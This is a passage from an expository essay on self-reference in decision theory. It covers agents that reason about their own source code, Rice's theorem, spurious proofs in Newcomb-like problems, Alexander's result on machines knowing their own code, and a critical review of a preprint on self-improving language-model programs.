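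Another comment there describes a world program that does not contain the agent's text. It calls `agent1()` and `agent2()`, while the agent knows its own code as `agent3()`. There are no calls to `agent3()` to replace, but if the agent can prove that all three programs are equivalent, it can choose as before.

### Why no program finds every copy

The replacement method would work if the agent could first find every disguised copy of itself, but no program can do this for all possible worlds. Suppose the agent returns 1 and some program could test whether any other program also returns 1. The following function takes a program p and an input z and outputs a new program.

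```python
def disguise(p, z):
    return f"lambda y: (({p})({z!r}), 1)[1]"
```

The new program runs p on z, discards the result and returns 1. It therefore returns the same value as the agent exactly when p halts on z. A test for copies would solve the halting problem, so no such test exists.

This is a case of Rice's theorem. Higuchi applies a similar argument to programs that always return 0 and points out that the step writing the new program always halts even if the new program does not.

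Rice's theorem only rules out a method that works for all programs. In a particular world, an agent may be able to find every copy of itself, and a search for proofs can identify many copies whose code looks different.

Equal output is also too loose a criterion for a copy. Suppose the agent returns 1 and the world program contains a clock that happens to return 1. The clock would have returned 1 whatever the agent did, so the agent should not treat it as a prediction. The agent needs a proof of equality that does not depend on which action it takes. It can get one for `agent2()` by comparing the two programs, but for the clock it would first have to prove that its own output is 1.

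Slepnev's agent cannot find such a proof within its length limit. The limit therefore helps the agent distinguish copies from coincidences, although nobody chose it for this purpose.

### Treating the output as a variable

The agent could instead treat its output as a variable a and ignore the program that produces it. The world program then becomes an ordinary function W(a). In Newcomb's problem, W(1) = 1,000,000 for taking one box and W(2) = 1,000 for taking both, and the agent takes the action with the higher value.

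Treating the agent's action as a variable eliminates spurious proofs. In the choice between two bills, the agent could prove that the $10 bill was worth nothing because its own code ensured that it would not take that bill. With a variable a for the action, the world program is W(a) = a, and no axiom determines which bill a stands for. If the system proved "if a = 10, then W(a) = 0", that statement would have to hold for every value of a, but it is false when a = 10. The agent therefore does not need a rule that makes it contradict proofs about its own action.

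But someone has to decide which parts of the world program to replace with a. If a description of Newcomb's problem mentions a prediction of "your" choice, the word "your" already shows which part to replace. If the description instead contains a detailed simulation of a brain, the agent has to recognise that the simulation is of itself.

For this step, the agent can use Kleene's theorem to compute its own text, replace every occurrence of that text in the world program with the variable `a`, and ignore its code from then on. This finds only exact copies. To replace `agent2()` as well, the agent has to prove that the two programs agree, which requires reasoning about its source code again. So the variable confines self-reference to the preparation of the problem but does not eliminate it.

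The payoff can also depend on the agent's source code instead of its output. CliqueBot, for instance, compares source codes. An agent that cooperates with it gets 2 if the agent's text matches CliqueBot's and −1 otherwise, so cooperation has no single value W(C). Similarly, the version of FairBot with limited proofs may cooperate with a simple program that cooperates but defect against a complicated one because it finds no short proof. In both cases the payoff is a function of the whole program, so the unknown has to be a program instead of an action.

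Random choices are another remedy for spurious proofs, but they do not remove the need for the variable. If the prediction and the act use the same random number, that number already shows where the copies are. If they use separate numbers, the agent still has to find out how the prediction and the act are connected.

### How common such problems are

Kleene's theorem shows that self-referential programs exist, but not that they are common. Every program p trivially satisfies one of Kleene's equations, because p is a solution when the rule is f(x, y) = φ_p(y), which ignores x. Satisfying such an equation can therefore make a program self-referential only if the rule uses x.

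In many decisions, the action affects the payoff in only one place. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella doesn't need to consider whether the weather depends on a computation of the same decision. In other cases, such as the original program for Newcomb's problem, the copies of the agent are easy to see in the world's code. According to a comment on *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, most proofs about the consequences of an action only require finding the calls to the agent, not examining its code. In such cases, replacing the calls with constants works well.

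The agent's builder also has an easier task than the agent. According to another comment there, the agent cannot tell where the world program ends and its own code begins, but a person can. A builder who has the world program can run it with different agents and compare the payoffs without circularity.

Real agents rarely have their own source code. People do not, so they cannot search the world for copies of it. A person could instead ask what would happen if everyone with the same memories and experiences made the same choice. But two people could share all of these and still choose differently if one had a hidden fault that made him defect.

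Two people could also compare their reasoning. Someone about to defect might ask whether the other player would think of the same argument and find it convincing. This needs no source code, but the argument then refers to itself, because it depends partly on whether the other player would accept that same argument.

These points count strongly against the claim that ordinary agents in ordinary problems face circular equations, but the circularity remains where a reliable predictor exists. In that case the payoff depends on the decision through both the act and the prediction, whether or not the agent can read its own code. Vladimir_Nesov points out that statements such as "agent() == 1" are unusual because an agent normally cannot deduce whether they are true but can make them true by acting.

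### A machine that knows its own code

Even an agent that has its own code cannot know everything about itself. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2018) studies idealised machines that can do arithmetic and logic, reason about their own knowledge, and know whatever follows from what they know. Such a machine's knowledge is *factive* if everything it knows is true. The machine knows its own factivity if it knows KA → A for every sentence A, where KA means that the machine knows A.

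A machine with factive knowledge cannot know both its own code and that its knowledge is factive. Suppose the machine knows that its knowledge consists of the sentences that program n lists. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that is provably equivalent to "program n does not list G". If the machine also knows that its knowledge is factive, a contradiction follows.

1. The machine knows G ↔ ¬KG, from the diagonal lemma and its knowledge of its code.
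2. It knows KG → G, because it knows its own factivity.
3. If KG were true, G would be true by step 2, and KG would then be false by step 1. The machine can follow this reasoning, so it knows ¬KG.
4. By step 1, it therefore also knows G, so KG is true.
5. But the machine knows ¬KG, and everything it knows is true, so KG is false.

Philosophers and logicians had published several versions of this result. Alexander observes that their proofs all assume, in some form, that the machine knows its own factivity. He drops this assumption and constructs a machine that knows exactly which program it is.

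For each number n, let Σ(n) be a set of axioms that contains Peano arithmetic, basic principles about knowledge, and the statement that the machine knows exactly the sentences that program n lists. It also contains the statement that the machine knows each of these axioms. A computable transformation F turns n into a program that lists all the consequences of Σ(n).

By the recursion theorem, there is an n for which program n and program F(n) list the same sentences. Let the machine know exactly the consequences of Σ(n) for this n. Then the axiom about program n is true, because program n lists exactly what the machine knows. Alexander checks that the other axioms are also true, so the machine's knowledge is factive. The machine knows its own code but does not know that its knowledge is factive.

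Timothy Carlson had already proved the complementary result that a truthful machine can know that its knowledge is factive and that it has some code, as long as it does not know which code.

Alexander also reports that several machines can all know one another's exact code if each knows the factivity only of machines that come earlier in an ordering. The ordering must not contain an endless descending chain, in which one machine relies on a second, the second on a third, and so on. With such a chain, no machines of this kind exist, at least if they also know some basic facts about computable ordinals.

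The agent that searches for proofs about payoffs can find a theorem and act on it without knowing its own factivity. The builder argues outside the agent that the theorem's conclusion is true, and that argument assumes that PA is consistent.

### Self-reference in language models

Language models did not come from Kleene's construction, which raises the question of what the recursion theorems imply for them. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, preprint, July 2026) applies the theorems to AI systems that improve themselves. It contains theorems about a formal model, a conjecture, and a review of experiments.

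The formal model is a program that computes its own text and simulates itself for at most T steps. It then evaluates the simulation and outputs a modified version of its text. A recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists if the evaluation and the modification always halt. The modified program can do the same, which gives a sequence of programs.

If "improvement" depends only on a program's behaviour, Rice's theorem implies that no program can decide, for every possible modification, whether it is an improvement. An evaluator can avoid this problem by checking only what happens within T steps, but it may then miss later consequences.

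Another theorem states that any program of this kind can reach every possible source code through a finite series of modifications. This is too strong as stated, because the paper defines the series so that each program determines the next one, and a program whose modification rule changes nothing therefore always stays the same. The proof instead uses convenient rules, first one that tries all texts in turn and then one that outputs the desired text. It therefore shows only that a program can reach any source code if its rules are suitably chosen.

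The same objection applies to a corollary of that theorem. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a safety rule in a program's source code is never guaranteed from within, and that an outside boundary has to enforce it. But in the formal model, a program whose modifications never affect the rule will keep it. Enforcing safety rules from outside may still be sensible for real systems, where it is hard to establish what later modifications will do.

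A third theorem states that a program that can compute and carry out any edit to its own source code must store a description of its working code and have a part that expands the description, as a quine does. The proof starts from the fact that a finite program cannot contain a complete copy of itself. This rules out the most obvious alternative, but not every other way for a program to compute its own text. Moss proved that quines have essentially one form, but only for a very small system of programs.

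The remaining theorems relate the model to Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a program that rewrites itself only when it has proved that the change is beneficial. Zhang and colleagues prove that their program makes the same changes as a Gödel machine if it uses the same proof search and the same criterion. The result holds only if the evaluation and modification steps are replaced with suitable ones, so it does not apply to every self-improving program.

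The paper's main claim about self-improvement is a conjecture that, in the formal model, a system can keep modifying itself only if it starts with the introspective structure described above. The conjecture was inspired by John von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves. According to the paper, the structure would not guarantee steadily better performance, which also depends on the goal and on how the system evaluates changes.

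An agent based on a language model consists of the model's *weights*, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and ordinary code that calls the model. Kleene's theorem applies directly to the code. The code and weights together also form a program, so some programs of this kind compute with their own entire text. But the theorem does not imply that a given trained model is one of them.

Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current models have complete access to themselves. A model's weights are far too large to fit in its context window. An agent that rewrites the code around a model leaves the model itself unchanged.

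Experiments on more limited self-knowledge give mixed results. In one study that the paper reviews, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict that behaviour. In another study, models could infer settings such as the amount of randomness in their output, but were no more accurate about their own settings than about another model's. This suggests that they inferred the settings from the output, without special access to their own internal states.

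A language model can face a reliable predictor without having access to its own weights. Anyone who has the weights can run a second copy of the model on the same input with the same random numbers and use its output as the prediction. The model's payoff can then depend on its output in two places, the copy's run and its own, although the model has no source code from which to prove this.
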